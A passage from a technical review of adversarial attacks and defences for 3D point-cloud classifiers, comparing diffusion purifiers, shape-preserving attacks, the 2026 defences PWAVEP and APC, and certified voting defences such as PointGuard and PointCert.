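PointDP, the 2022 defence by Sun and colleagues, adds noise in one calculation:

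$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\, \epsilon$$

Here $x_a$ is the attacked cloud, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha(t^*)$ falls as $t^*$ grows. The model learned a 200-step process, but PointDP adds noise only up to step 10 before denoising. Adding more noise would remove more of the attack but also more of the object. Point clouds have no colour or texture to guide the denoiser, so it also receives a latent code $z = e(x_a)$ from an encoder. Because the encoder computes this code from the attacked cloud, the attacker has a second way to influence the output.

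Sun and colleagues first compared PointDP with IF-Defense on six classifiers. They ran the PGD and AdvPC attacks for 200 steps, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 or an $L_2$ budget of 1.25. The table gives the mean accuracy over the six classifiers. ONet and ConvONet are the two implicit networks that IF-Defense can use.

| Attack on the classifier alone | IF-Defense (ONet) | IF-Defense (ConvONet) | PointDP |
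|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 62.1% | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| AdvPC, $L_\infty$ | 62.3% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 71.4% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| AdvPC, $L_2$ | 65.5% | 62.1% | 74.7% |

IF-Defense supposedly scored between 90.0% and 93.5% before the attacks. The ConvONet figures are identical to those for the undefended classifiers, so they probably don't describe the defended system. Wu and colleagues' figure of 87.6% for PointNet is a more believable score before an attack.

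Sun and colleagues show LPC's results in a chart and report that it trails PointDP by an average of 40.3 points. That puts LPC at about 36%, compared with the 89.51% that Li and colleagues had reported under JGBA. Sun and colleagues wrote that LPC "actually achieves trivial robustness".

PointDP acknowledges that none of this was a strict adaptive test, because the attacks still targeted the classifier itself. Its best-known figure, an average robust accuracy of 75.9%, is also a static score. It is the mean of the last column above, and those attacks did not account for PointDP. The published version still gives its lead over earlier methods as 12.6 to 40.3 points.

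### How PointDP's designers attacked it

Sun and colleagues then attacked the whole defence in two main ways. The first attack uses PGD to push the latent code $e(x)$ as far as possible from the code of the clean cloud. They measured this distance in two ways and reported whichever gave the lower accuracy. The second follows the gradient of the classifier's error back through the denoising process. They label it BPDA, although it estimates the real gradient instead of swapping in a simpler function. They also ran AutoAttack with gradients averaged over the random noise, and the black-box attacks SPSA and Nattack.

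These accuracies are means over the six classifiers, which averaged 87.5% on clean clouds. The PGD and AdvPC rows appear to be for the attacks on the latent code.

| Attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the latent code | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| AdvPC on the latent code | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| PGD through the denoiser | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| AutoAttack, averaged over noise | 78.1% | 74.5% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 77.7% | 76.3% |
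| Nattack (black-box) | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Adding points left 84.2%, and dropping 200 points left 71.9%. The lowest figure for any single classifier was 61.3%, for PointNet with dropped points.

Knowing about the defence hardly helped the attacker. PGD through the denoiser left accuracy only 1.4 points lower than PGD on the bare classifier under $L_\infty$, and 1.2 points lower under $L_2$. By contrast, attacking the whole DUP-Net defence had cut accuracy to zero. Ten steps of noise may remove most of what an attacker can achieve within these budgets, or the gradients may have been too poor to guide the attack.

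The results can't settle this. Sun and colleagues call PGD through the denoiser the strongest adaptive attack and the black-box attacks "much less effective". But on DGCNN under $L_\infty$, the black-box Nattack reduced accuracy to 74.4%, while PGD through the denoiser reduced it only to 79.2%, which again points to gradient masking.

But the gap could also be chance, because Sun and colleagues ran these attacks on only 128 clouds to limit the computation. At 77% accuracy, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven points. The static attacks in the previous table used the full test set of 2,468 clouds, so small differences between the two tables mean little.

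The attack on the latent code has the same weakness as Wu and colleagues' attack on IF-Defense. It is designed to make the code unusual but does not check whether the label changes. Under $L_2$, the PGD version left accuracy within about one percentage point of accuracy on clean inputs, so we can learn almost nothing about the defence from it.

Sun and colleagues admit that PointDP depends on gradient obfuscation, but argue that "proper usage of gradient obfuscation could still serve as a good defense" if it is sophisticated enough. Athalye and colleagues had rejected that position for images in 2018. Sun and colleagues also say that a stronger attack might break PointDP.

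### Doubts about the gradient

Lee (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned how researchers tested these purifiers on images. The tests mostly used well-known white-box attacks, often tailored to adversarial training, and nobody knew whether those were the most effective attacks on a diffusion purifier. The paper proposes a new guideline for measuring the robustness of purification.

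That criticism applies to PointDP, because its gradient attack comes from DiffPure, a diffusion purifier for images. The attack treats denoising as a continuous process and recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along it. This saves memory because the attacker doesn't have to store every intermediate result. But the recovered gradient closely matches the true one only when the steps are small, and a defence that denoises in ten steps may take steps that are too large.

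Saving memory also matters less here, because ten intermediate clouds of 1,024 points are small. An attacker could probably store everything and apply the chain rule to the actual steps. The gradient would still vary with the random noise, so the attacker would have to average it over many runs. Sun and colleagues did average for AutoAttack, but they differentiated the denoiser approximately.

### Later attacks on the latent code

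In 2024, *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* repeated several of the adaptive attacks on PointDP with the same $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and 200 steps, and reported much worse results.

| Classifier | Test | Clean | PGD through denoiser | AdvPC on latent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 2022 | 87.9% | 78.6% | 76.8% |
| PointNet++ | 2024 | 78.0% | 64.5% | 38.9% |
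| PCT | 2022 | 87.0% | 76.1% | 79.8% |
| PCT | 2024 | 81.2% | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| CurveNet | 2022 | 88.0% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| CurveNet | 2024 | 80.4% | 65.0% | 49.7% |

Part of the difference probably comes from the classifiers. PointDP works best when the classifier has trained on purified clouds, and the lower clean accuracy in 2024 suggests that these classifiers had not. This would explain the loss of six to ten percentage points on clean clouds, but it doesn't directly explain why PointNet++ fell 39 points under attack, compared with 11 in the 2022 test. A classifier that performs poorly on purified clouds may also be easier to fool, however.

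Oddly, in the 2024 results under the $L_2$ budget, CurveNet scored 87.5% when PGD attacked the latent code but only 80.4% on clean clouds. The clean and attacked clouds came from different halves of the test set, but a random split should rarely produce a gap that large. The 38.9% is evidence that the latent code is a weak point, but it would be more convincing if another team reproduced it with retrained classifiers. Both studies also used the same DiffPure approximation to compute gradients through the denoiser, so the 2024 results don't resolve the doubts about that approximation.

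The paper's own proposal, purified self-training, keeps updating the classifier while it is in use. The system purifies each incoming cloud and trains the classifier on its most confident predictions as if they were correct labels. A second loss term keeps the features of incoming clouds close to those of the clean training set. The method raised accuracy under AdvPC on the latent code from 38.9% to 64.2% on PointNet++ and from 50.3% to 59.8% on PCT.

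The attacker in that test could see only the classifier's original weights, not the updated ones. The defence helped by a similar amount against black-box attacks, which suggests that hiding the updates doesn't fully explain its success. But an attacker who supplies many of the incoming clouds also supplies training data, and could try to teach the classifier the wrong labels. The attacks tested aimed only at misclassification and didn't try this.

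### Choosing how much noise to add

In *Ada3Diff*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion model that receives only the noisy cloud, without a latent code, and they vary the amount of noise. They argue that a fixed amount is too much for a subtle attack and too little for a crude one. The defence fits a plane to each point's neighbourhood and measures the point's distance from it. The average of these distances estimates how distorted the cloud is, and more distorted clouds get more diffusion steps. The defence repeats the procedure over several rounds.

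| Attack | No defence | IF-Defense | Fixed noise | Ada3Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 83.7% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| AdvPC | 0.9% | 62.3% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| AOF | 0.0% | 47.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| Dropping 200 points | 75.2% | 77.6% | 75.4% | 78.1% |

The AOF attack allows larger distortions so that it transfers better between networks. The diffusion model accounts for most of the improvement over IF-Defense, and adapting the noise adds between half a point and three points. Zhang and colleagues list one distortion figure for each attack, so every defence presumably received the same attacked clouds. If so, these results are static too.

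Adapting the noise also gives an attacker a new weakness to exploit. If a patch of surface moves as a block, it stays flat, so its points remain close to their fitted planes and the distortion estimate stays low. The defence would then add too little noise to remove much of the attack. SOR misses such patches for the same reason.

In *PCLD*, Gülşen, Cengiz and colleagues (2024) apply diffusion inside the classifier as well as to its input. They train a separate diffusion model for the features at each layer because they assume that an attack pushes the features further from their clean values as they pass through the network. The classifier needs no retraining.

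Their evaluation gives the defender information that no real defender has. They searched for the best number of diffusion steps separately for each attack, for both their own method and PointDP. On CurveNet, for example, their method uses 100 steps at the input against PGD and 5 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. A deployed system would have to choose one setting before knowing which attack was coming, so it would be less accurate against some attacks.

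Even with that help, both diffusion methods lost to the older IF-Defense under PGD with an $L_2$ budget.

| Classifier | No defence | IF-Defense | PointDP | PCLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.0% | 78.3% | 33.7% | 51.9% |
| PointNet++ | 1.2% | 83.7% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| DGCNN | 2.2% | 81.9% | 77.4% | 79.4% |
| PCT | 9.8% | 81.0% | 62.0% | 73.7% |
| CurveNet | 9.4% | 80.4% | 74.9% | 76.9% |

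Sun and colleagues had found the opposite order on average, and reported 80.1% for PointDP on PointNet under the same type of attack. Differences in budget or in how each team trained its classifiers might explain the reversal. Gülşen and colleagues tested all these defences with attacks on the classifier, so IF-Defense's first place is another static result. JGBA had already reduced IF-Defense to 5.4% on PointNet.

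## Shape-preserving attacks and the purifiers of 2026

Outlier filters rely on attacks leaving stray points, and purifiers that redraw the surface rely on attacks distorting it. Since 2020, many attackers have kept the surface smooth and evenly covered with points, which gives both kinds of defence less to correct. Two defences from 2026 respond to such attacks. *PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters out fine detail around suspicious points, and *APC* trains a small network to undo the attacker's changes. Both papers report high accuracy in what they call a white-box setting, but neither reports an attack computed through its own purifier.

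### Attacks without outliers

GeoA3, from 2020, adds a curvature penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective, alongside the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. Lou, Jia and colleagues, in *Hide in Thicket* (2024), reuse its measure of the curvature at a point $p$:

$$C(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in \mathrm{kNN}(p)} \left|\left\langle \frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|},\, n_p \right\rangle\right|$$

Here $n_p$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and $C$ is zero where the surface is flat. If a point rises 0.01 above neighbours that are 0.03 away, $C$ increases to about 0.32, while the point's distance to them grows only from 0.030 to 0.032. SOR would keep that point because 0.032 is below the threshold of 0.0355 in the earlier example, even though the curvature penalty would be large. An attack that keeps the penalty low will therefore usually get past the filter.

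SI-Adv (2022) slides points along the surface. At each point it turns the coordinate system so that two axes lie in the tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the surface there, and it changes only those two coordinates. This is equivalent to removing the perpendicular part of each step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \langle \delta, n \rangle\, n$$

If a point on a sphere of radius 1 moves 0.05 along the tangent plane, it ends up about 0.001 off the surface. This changes the spacing of the points but barely alters the shape.

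GSDA (2022) changes frequencies instead of coordinates. It links every point to its nearest neighbours and forms the matrix $L = D - A$, where $A$ records the links and $D$ counts them for each point. For any list $h$ with one value per point,

$$h^{\top} L h = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} (h_i - h_j)^2$$

This sum is small when linked points have similar values. The eigenvectors of $L$ therefore range from patterns that change slowly across the whole object (low frequencies) to patterns that change sharply between neighbours (high frequencies). Multiplying the coordinates by these eigenvectors gives the amount of each pattern in the cloud. GSDA alters those amounts and converts the result back into coordinates.

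*Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (Liu, Hu and Li, 2022) extends GSDA. It reports that the lowest 100 of 1,024 frequencies hold almost 75% of a typical cloud's energy and carry its rough shape, and it adds a penalty on changes to the lowest 400, which pushes the attack into fine detail. At a 100% success rate against PointNet, the $L_2$ change was 0.15, compared with 0.17 for the original GSDA and 0.44 for GeoA3. The paper also proposes a defence that trains the classifier on a mixture of ordinary and low-frequency clouds, then shows it only the low frequencies of each test cloud.

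ε-ISO, also from 2022, bends the object. A sheet of paper can curl without stretching, so distances measured along its surface stay the same even though the shape changes. Mathematicians call such a change an isometry. ε-ISO works on a mesh of the object and penalises changes in Gaussian curvature, a quantity that bending without stretching preserves. At each step it also finds the rotation, scaling and shift under which the attack works worst, and improves the attack for that case, which helps it survive printing and rescanning.

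HiT-ADV, the attack in *Hide in Thicket*, allows visible changes of shape but puts the largest ones where people are unlikely to notice them. Lou and colleagues argue that people know what a smooth tabletop should look like but have no firm expectation about an intricate surface. Their attack scores each point by its importance to the classifier and by how much the curvature varies around it. It picks high-scoring points as centres $c_i$, gives each centre a displacement $\delta_i$, and spreads the displacements smoothly over the cloud:

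$$x_j' = x_j + \frac{\sum_i G_{ij}\,\delta_i}{\sum_i G_{ij}}, \qquad G_{ij} = e^{-\|c_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}$$

Neighbouring points have nearly the same weights, so they move together and form a smooth bump, without the gap that opens at the edge of a patch raised as a block. Suppose a bump of width $\sigma = 0.3$ lifts the surface by 0.1 at its peak. On its steepest part, two points 0.03 apart rise by amounts that differ by about 0.006, so the distance between them grows from 0.0300 to 0.0306. SOR would detect almost no change, even though the peak has moved by a tenth of the object's radius.

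### Tests against the older defences

Lou and colleagues tested SOR and DUP-Net with static attacks. A year later, *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025) repeated many of the comparisons and added two more attacks, Mani-ADV and its own CageAttack. The table gives attack success rates against PointNet, so higher figures are worse for the defender.

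| Attack | SOR (Lou) | SOR (Tang) | DUP-Net (Lou) | DUP-Net (Tang) | IF-Defense (Tang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | 18.8% | 48.0% | 13.7% | 56.7% | 13.7% |
| SI-Adv | 50.2% | 47.1% | 56.7% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| ε-ISO | 19.8% | 18.6% | 19.6% | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| HiT-ADV | 87.9% | 32.9% | 72.3% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Mani-ADV | – | 87.0% | – | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| CageAttack | – | 67.6% | – | 52.0% | 25.2% |

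HiT-ADV gets past SOR 87.9% of the time in one paper and 32.9% in the other, on the same network and dataset. Results in the two 2026 defence papers differ as widely, with PointNet and SOR keeping 16.7% accuracy under HiT-ADV in *APC* and 59.6% in *PWAVEP*. As with the kNN attack, differences in how long each team kept optimising probably explain most of this. Some figures may also be wrong, since two of Tang and colleagues' figures for GeoA3 match, to two decimal places, figures that Lou and colleagues reported for other combinations of attack and defence.

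Adversarial training did not help against HiT-ADV in Lou and colleagues' tests. Against a PointNet trained on points shifted within an $L_2$ budget of 1, HiT-ADV succeeded 99.8% of the time and SI-Adv 36.2%. HiT-ADV moves whole regions, which training on small movements of separate points had not covered.

### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

CageAttack surrounds the object with a coarse cage of triangles and expresses each point as a fixed weighted average of the cage's corners. The attacker moves only the corners, and the points follow smoothly. In Tang and colleagues' tests against IF-Defense, the attack succeeded 25.2% of the time on PointNet, but 71.6% on PCT and 63.2% on Mamba3D.

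Mani-ADV, which stretches a flat map of the object's surface, was even harder to stop. It beat IF-Defense in over 80% of cases on five of the six networks, without any sign that the attacker had modelled the defence. However, it visibly distorts the object. Ten people compared the results of five attacks on 100 objects and chose the most plausible version of each. They picked CageAttack 64% of the time, HiT-ADV 20.7% and Mani-ADV 9.3%. This comparison ranks the attacks but doesn't establish whether anyone would have noticed a CageAttack object among clean ones.

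*3D-ANC*, a defence paper from late 2025, reports much lower scores for the older defences. In its tests, a shape-invariant attack reduced DGCNN's accuracy to 6.2% with SOR, 8.1% with DUP-Net, 13.5% with a diffusion purifier and 3.7% with adversarial training. Accuracy was 28.4% with the paper's own defence and 41.9% with PointCutMix, which trains on mixtures of two clouds. For DGCNN with SOR under SI-Adv, the 2026 papers report 61.8% (*PWAVEP*) and 74.9% (*APC*). Unless the versions of the attack differ greatly, at least one set of figures must be a poor guide to how well SOR resists it.

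*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram et al., 2026) targets topology, meaning features such as holes and enclosed cavities. The attack measures how long each feature persists as the points grow into overlapping balls, then moves the points to change those lifetimes while looking for a misclassification. It succeeded 99.86% of the time on PointNet and every time on DGCNN, but it was tested only on undefended networks. The topological term in its loss may not matter much, since the attack still succeeded 99.19% of the time on PointNet with the classification loss alone. Another term, more relevant to the defences of 2026, penalises any difference between a point's movement and the average movement of its neighbours, which suppresses high-frequency changes.

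### PWAVEP

PWAVEP rests on the claim that imperceptible attacks concentrate in high graph frequencies. Li and colleagues support it with two distance measures. Chamfer distance depends mainly on the total energy of the change, whatever its frequency. Earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other, has a bound that shrinks as frequency rises:

$$\mathrm{EMD} \le \frac{\sqrt{|E|}}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{k \ge 2} \frac{\hat{\Delta}_k^2}{\lambda_k}}$$

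Here $N$ is the number of points, $|E|$ the number of links between them, $\hat{\Delta}_k$ the size of the change at frequency $k$, and $\lambda_k$ the corresponding eigenvalue. In a high-frequency change, neighbours move in opposite directions and much of the movement cancels. To check this, Li and colleagues injected changes of equal energy into ten frequency bands. Chamfer distance stayed almost constant, while earth mover's distance fell as the frequency rose.

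The experiment shows that fine noise produces a smaller earth mover's distance than a broad deformation, but it doesn't show where real attacks put their changes. Most attacks in this field penalise Chamfer distance, which gave an attacker no reason to favour high frequencies in the same experiment. GSDA's extended version does favour them, because it includes a penalty added for that purpose. HiT-ADV and CageAttack deform the object smoothly, and AOF, an attack already used against earlier defences, is designed to target low frequencies.

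The defence works in four steps and needs no training.

1. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and applies a graph wavelet transform. Ordinary graph frequencies describe the whole object at once, whereas a wavelet coefficient describes changes of a certain fineness around one point.
2. It classifies the cloud, treats the predicted label as correct, and computes how strongly each wavelet coefficient affects the classifier's loss. The loss includes a term for the size of the features at one inner layer.
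3. It scores each point by adding up the effects of its high-frequency coefficients, plus $(d_i - \bar{d})^2$, where $d_i$ is the average distance to its neighbours and $\bar{d}$ is the mean of these values over the cloud.
4. It sets the most influential high-frequency coefficient to zero for the points ranked just below the top 1%, down to the top 10%. It then rebuilds the cloud and deletes the top 1%.

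For a cloud of 1,024 points, this means filtering about 92 points and deleting 10. Accuracy on clean clouds falls by only about one percentage point. The table gives accuracy for PointNet on ModelNet40. Eidos is another attack designed to be imperceptible. The low-pass filter is a simple baseline from Li and colleagues that removes all graph frequencies above a cutoff.

| Attack | No defence | SOR | PointCVaR | Low-pass filter | PWAVEP |
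|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eidos | 0.0% | 75.5% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| GeoA3 | 0.0% | 62.3% | 75.7% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| GSDA | 0.0% | 69.4% | 73.1% | 78.1% | 76.9% |
| HiT-ADV | 5.3% | 59.6% | 65.6% | 60.1% | 66.5% |
| SI-Adv | 0.0% | 63.1% | 65.9% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

PWAVEP's lowest score is 66.5%, against HiT-ADV, which is less than one point above PointCVaR and about seven above SOR. The low-pass filter scores 60.1% against the same attack, nearly the same as SOR. We would expect this if HiT-ADV puts much of its change in low frequencies, which both PWAVEP and the low-pass filter leave alone. PWAVEP does better on the other networks.

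| Network | Eidos | GeoA3 | GSDA | HiT-ADV | SI-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurveNet | 88.0% | 82.6% | 87.6% | 82.5% | 85.4% |
| DGCNN | 82.3% | 74.5% | 87.1% | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| PointNet++ | 89.8% | 85.1% | 89.1% | 82.1% | 83.7% |

Other defences sometimes beat PWAVEP. On DGCNN, the simple low-pass filter did better against GeoA3 (77.2%) and SI-Adv (75.7%), as did the diffusion purifier Ada3Diff. On a second dataset, ShapeNet, PWAVEP usually scored above 90%, but against HiT-ADV on CurveNet it scored only 72.9%, while PointCVaR scored 76.2%.

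In a separate test with added points, PWAVEP brought PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 91.1%. PointNet's clean accuracy is usually 87% to 89%, so Li and colleagues may have counted only objects that the network classified correctly before the attack, which would slightly inflate their percentages relative to those in other papers.

The best inner layer for the loss also varied with the attack and the dataset. Li and colleagues recommend choosing it on a small validation set, which is awkward because the defence assumes the defender has no clean data. When the defender can't see the classifier's gradients, PWAVEP can estimate them from its outputs, but it then performs about 5 points worse on average and up to 19 points worse on PointNet++.

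### APC

APC, short for adversarial point counterattack, trains on pairs of clean and attacked clouds. For each point in an attacked cloud $x'$, the network combines a description of its neighbourhood with a description of the whole object, and outputs a correction $C$. The purified cloud is simply $x' + C$. Three losses guide the training:

$$L = L_{ce} + 5\,L_{geo} + 5\,L_{sem}$$

$L_{ce}$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{geo}$ is the one-way Chamfer distance from the purified cloud to the clean one, and $L_{sem}$ compares the features that the classifier computes from the two clouds. Because $L_{geo}$ is one-way, it does not penalise missing parts, but the other two terms discourage them. In the ablation tests, $L_{sem}$ contributed more to accuracy than $L_{geo}$.

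The correction network has 0.2 million parameters and takes 0.002 seconds per cloud, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense. It trains on clean clouds and three attacks (kNN, HiT-ADV and point dropping), using 30% of the training set for each, while the classifier stays fixed. SOR runs first in the finished system. The table gives the system's accuracy on ModelNet40, with undefended PointNet++ for comparison.

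| Attack | PointNet + APC | DGCNN + APC | PointNet++ + APC | PointNet++ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding points | 86.4% | 86.9% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Adding clusters | 86.3% | 86.8% | 87.5% | 15.6% |
| Plain shifting | 86.6% | 86.7% | 86.8% | 80.9% |
| kNN (in training) | 84.0% | 77.3% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| IFGM | 86.7% | 86.8% | 87.0% | 51.1% |
| PGD | 86.7% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 48.2% |
| HiT-ADV (in training) | 85.9% | 87.4% | 86.5% | 65.3% |
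| Dropping (in training) | 79.4% | 75.4% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| AdvPC | 81.5% | 76.7% | 82.6% | 13.2% |
| SI-Adv | 85.0% | 82.4% | 85.9% | 1.8% |
| GeoA3 | 83.3% | 83.9% | 84.6% | 33.7% |
| Average | 84.7% | 83.4% | 84.9% | 41.4% |

IFGM is an iterated gradient attack similar to PGD. The last column shows that several attacks largely failed even without a defence. One white-box shifting attack left undefended PointNet++ at 80.9% accuracy, so we can learn very little about a purifier by testing it against that attack. The attacks on PointNet were much stronger and reduced undefended accuracy to 6.0% on average, so the PointNet figures deserve more weight.

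Among the older purifiers, IF-Defense comes closest to APC, averaging 80.6% on PointNet. APC's lead on PointNet is 9.0 points on the three attacks it trained on and 2.3 points on the other eight. On DGCNN, the leads are 5.6 and 0.6 points. IF-Defense trains only on clean shapes, so much of APC's advantage comes from training on some of the test attacks.

Like adversarial training, APC is less accurate against attacks it was not trained on, although its accuracy against them is still respectable. Versions trained on a single attack averaged 86.2% accuracy against that attack and 74.8% against the rest. Adding a second and a third attack to the training mixture raised the overall average from 75.5% to 82.2% and then 84.7%.

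APC depends less on SOR than most earlier purifiers. According to the supplement to *APC*, removing SOR lowers APC's average accuracy on PointNet only from 84.7% to 83.9%, but lowers DUP-Net's from 72.3% to 55.3%. The supplement also tests PD-LTS, an ordinary denoiser that aims only to restore the geometry. Its accuracy was 7.3% against the kNN attack and 8.5% against HiT-ADV, so removing noise from the surface is not enough to defend against these attacks.

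APC can also protect a classifier it did not train with. A version trained with PointNet averaged 83.1% on PointNet++ and 81.5% on DGCNN. But versions trained with PointNet++ or DGCNN averaged 77.2% on PointNet, below IF-Defense's 80.6%. *APC* nevertheless describes the transferred network as consistently better than the baselines.

On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, APC's average accuracy was between 76.1% and 82.9% on the easiest version and between 68.3% and 74.4% on the hardest. These tests are less demanding than they appear, because the dataset has no surface normals and the researchers therefore used only seven attacks that need just coordinates, leaving out HiT-ADV, SI-Adv and GeoA3. Even so, APC's accuracy with DGCNN under AdvPC was 63.9% on the easiest version, compared with 76.6% for CausalPC, a defence that averages the classifier's outputs over many altered copies of a cloud.

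### What an adaptive test would involve

Li and colleagues give their attacker "full access to both the target model and the dataset". *APC* calls untargeted white-box attacks "the upper bound of attack strength". Both papers describe access to the classifier alone, and their attacks were static. The rest of this section is inferred from how the two defences work, and experiments would be needed to measure the accuracy they would keep under such tests.

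PWAVEP looks difficult to differentiate because it ranks points, deletes some and uses the classifier's gradients to decide which. But an attacker can treat those decisions as fixed for one step and recompute them before the next, as the attacks on SOR do. With the neighbour links fixed as well, everything left is linear:

$$g(X) \approx R\,W^{+} B\,W X$$

$W$ computes the wavelet coefficients, $B$ sets the chosen ones to zero, $W^{+}$ rebuilds the coordinates, and $R$ removes the deleted points. Gradients pass easily through all four matrices.

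A fair test would also need to include attacks that favour low frequencies, because PWAVEP is designed to leave the broad shape almost untouched. About 90% of the points keep all their wavelet coefficients, so an attacker could use smooth deformations to avoid most of the filtering. The 66.5% accuracy against HiT-ADV comes from a static test, in which the attack was not adapted to PWAVEP, so it is only an upper limit on accuracy against such an attacker. The deformations would still have to stay within a stated limit on visible distortion, because a large enough deformation turns one object into another.

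APC is simpler to attack because its correction network is small and mostly differentiable. The attacker would compute the classifier's loss on $x' + C(x')$, hold SOR's selection fixed for each step, and backpropagate to $x'$. DUP-Net's upsampler has the same position in its pipeline, and it gave no measurable protection once the attacker included it in the attack. APC might do better because, unlike the upsampler, it was trained on attacked clouds. But those attacks targeted only the classifier, so APC was not trained on inputs chosen to make its own corrections fail.

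APC also begins with a nearest-neighbour search, and similar layers in adversarially trained DGCNN may have hidden gradients from attackers. If accuracy stayed high under a gradient attack through APC, testers would also need to try a black-box attack such as SPSA before crediting the defence.

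## Certified defences and the limits of their guarantees

The scores of filters, purifiers and adversarially trained networks depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction. The limit may be a number of altered points, a total distance or an angle of rotation. Certified accuracy is the share of test clouds that the system classifies correctly and for which the proof holds up to that limit. If the proof is sound, no later attack within the limit can reduce accuracy below this figure.

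### Voting over random subsets

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposed a certified defence against attackers who may add, delete or modify points. It classifies many random subsets of $k$ points each and returns the label with the most votes. The attacker may alter only a limited number of points but may put them anywhere.

The proof works by counting subsets. If a cloud has $n$ points and the attacker modifies $r$ of them, a random subset avoids every modified point with probability

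$$q = \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The classifier sees exactly the same points in those subsets before and after the attack, so their votes can't change. In the worst case, all the other subsets voted for the correct class $y$ before the attack and vote for the runner-up $e$ after it. The share of votes for $y$ then falls by $1-q$ and the share for $e$ rises by the same amount, so the label is safe whenever

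$$p_y - p_e > 2(1-q)$$

With 1,024 points, 16 per subset and 10 modified points, $q$ is about 0.854. The attacker can therefore shift at most 14.6% of the votes, and any lead above 29.3 percentage points is safe. If 70% of subsets vote "chair" and 20% vote "sofa", the guarantee covers up to 18 modified points.

Adding or deleting points gives the attacker less power, because deletion only removes some of the old subsets and addition only creates new ones. The table gives the lead, in percentage points, that makes a prediction safe in a cloud of 1,024 points with $k=16$.

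| Points altered | Modified | Added | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 17.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 36.6 | 27.2 |
| 43 | 99.8 | 94.0 | 49.9 |

With 44 modified points, more than half the subsets contain at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote does not certify the prediction. Liu and colleagues show that improving the bound requires assumptions about the classifier.

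Gradient masking can't inflate these figures, because the proof doesn't use gradients. An attacker who knows every parameter of the network still can't change the votes of the untouched subsets.

### What PointGuard certifies

PointGuard samples 10,000 subsets because there are far too many to classify them all. It then computes statistical bounds on the vote shares. The bounds for a given cloud have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The experiments used ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points, with 16 points per subset and a PointNet trained on such subsets.

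When an attacker could modify 30 points, an existing attack reduced undefended PointNet to 0% accuracy, while PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7%. Liu and colleagues also compared PointGuard's guarantees against deletion with the accuracy DUP-Net had kept under one deletion attack. The last column of the table follows from their formula.

| Points deleted | PointGuard, certified | DUP-Net, one attack | Lead PointGuard needs |
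|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% | 32.8 points |
| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% | 55.2 points |
| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% | 70.5 points |

PointGuard's guaranteed accuracy is within about four percentage points of DUP-Net's static score. The comparison favours PointGuard somewhat, because DUP-Net's clouds had 1,024 points, so deleting 50 removed twice the share of the object that it did in PointGuard's tests. On 1,024-point clouds, PointGuard would need a lead of about 55 percentage points to certify 50 deletions, and its certified accuracy would probably be nearer 64%. But PointGuard's figures cover every possible choice of deleted points, including those no attack has tried yet.

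Liu and colleagues report that clean accuracy with this protection is slightly lower than undefended PointNet's. Clean accuracy must be at least 73.4%, since a cloud certified against 50 deletions is also classified correctly when no points are deleted. Reducing $k$ strengthens the guarantee because smaller subsets are less likely to contain an altered point, but it lowers clean accuracy because they are harder to recognise.

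The defence also needs 10,000 forward passes per cloud. Each pass takes little compute because it processes only 16 points, but together they process 160,000 points, about 78 times as many as the cloud contains.

### Dividing the cloud into separate groups

Random subsets overlap, so one altered point can affect many votes. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead puts each point into exactly one group, chosen by a hash (a scrambled but repeatable number) of the point's coordinates. An added or deleted point then affects one group, and a modified point affects at most two, the one it leaves and the one it joins.

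If $M_y$ groups vote for the winning class and $M_e$ for the runner-up, the number of points the attacker can alter without changing the label is, apart from a small adjustment for ties,

$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{M_y - M_e}{2\tau} \right\rfloor$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for added or deleted points and 2 for modified ones. With 300 votes for "chair" and 60 for "sofa", the label stays "chair" after up to 120 additions or 60 modifications. This guarantee involves no sampling, so it has no chance of error.

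Zhang and colleagues divided clouds of 10,000 points into 400 groups of about 25 points each. Together, the 400 passes process each point once, and classifying a cloud takes less than 0.51 seconds. When the attacker could alter any 50 points, PointCert's certified accuracy was 79%, compared with 0% for PointGuard.

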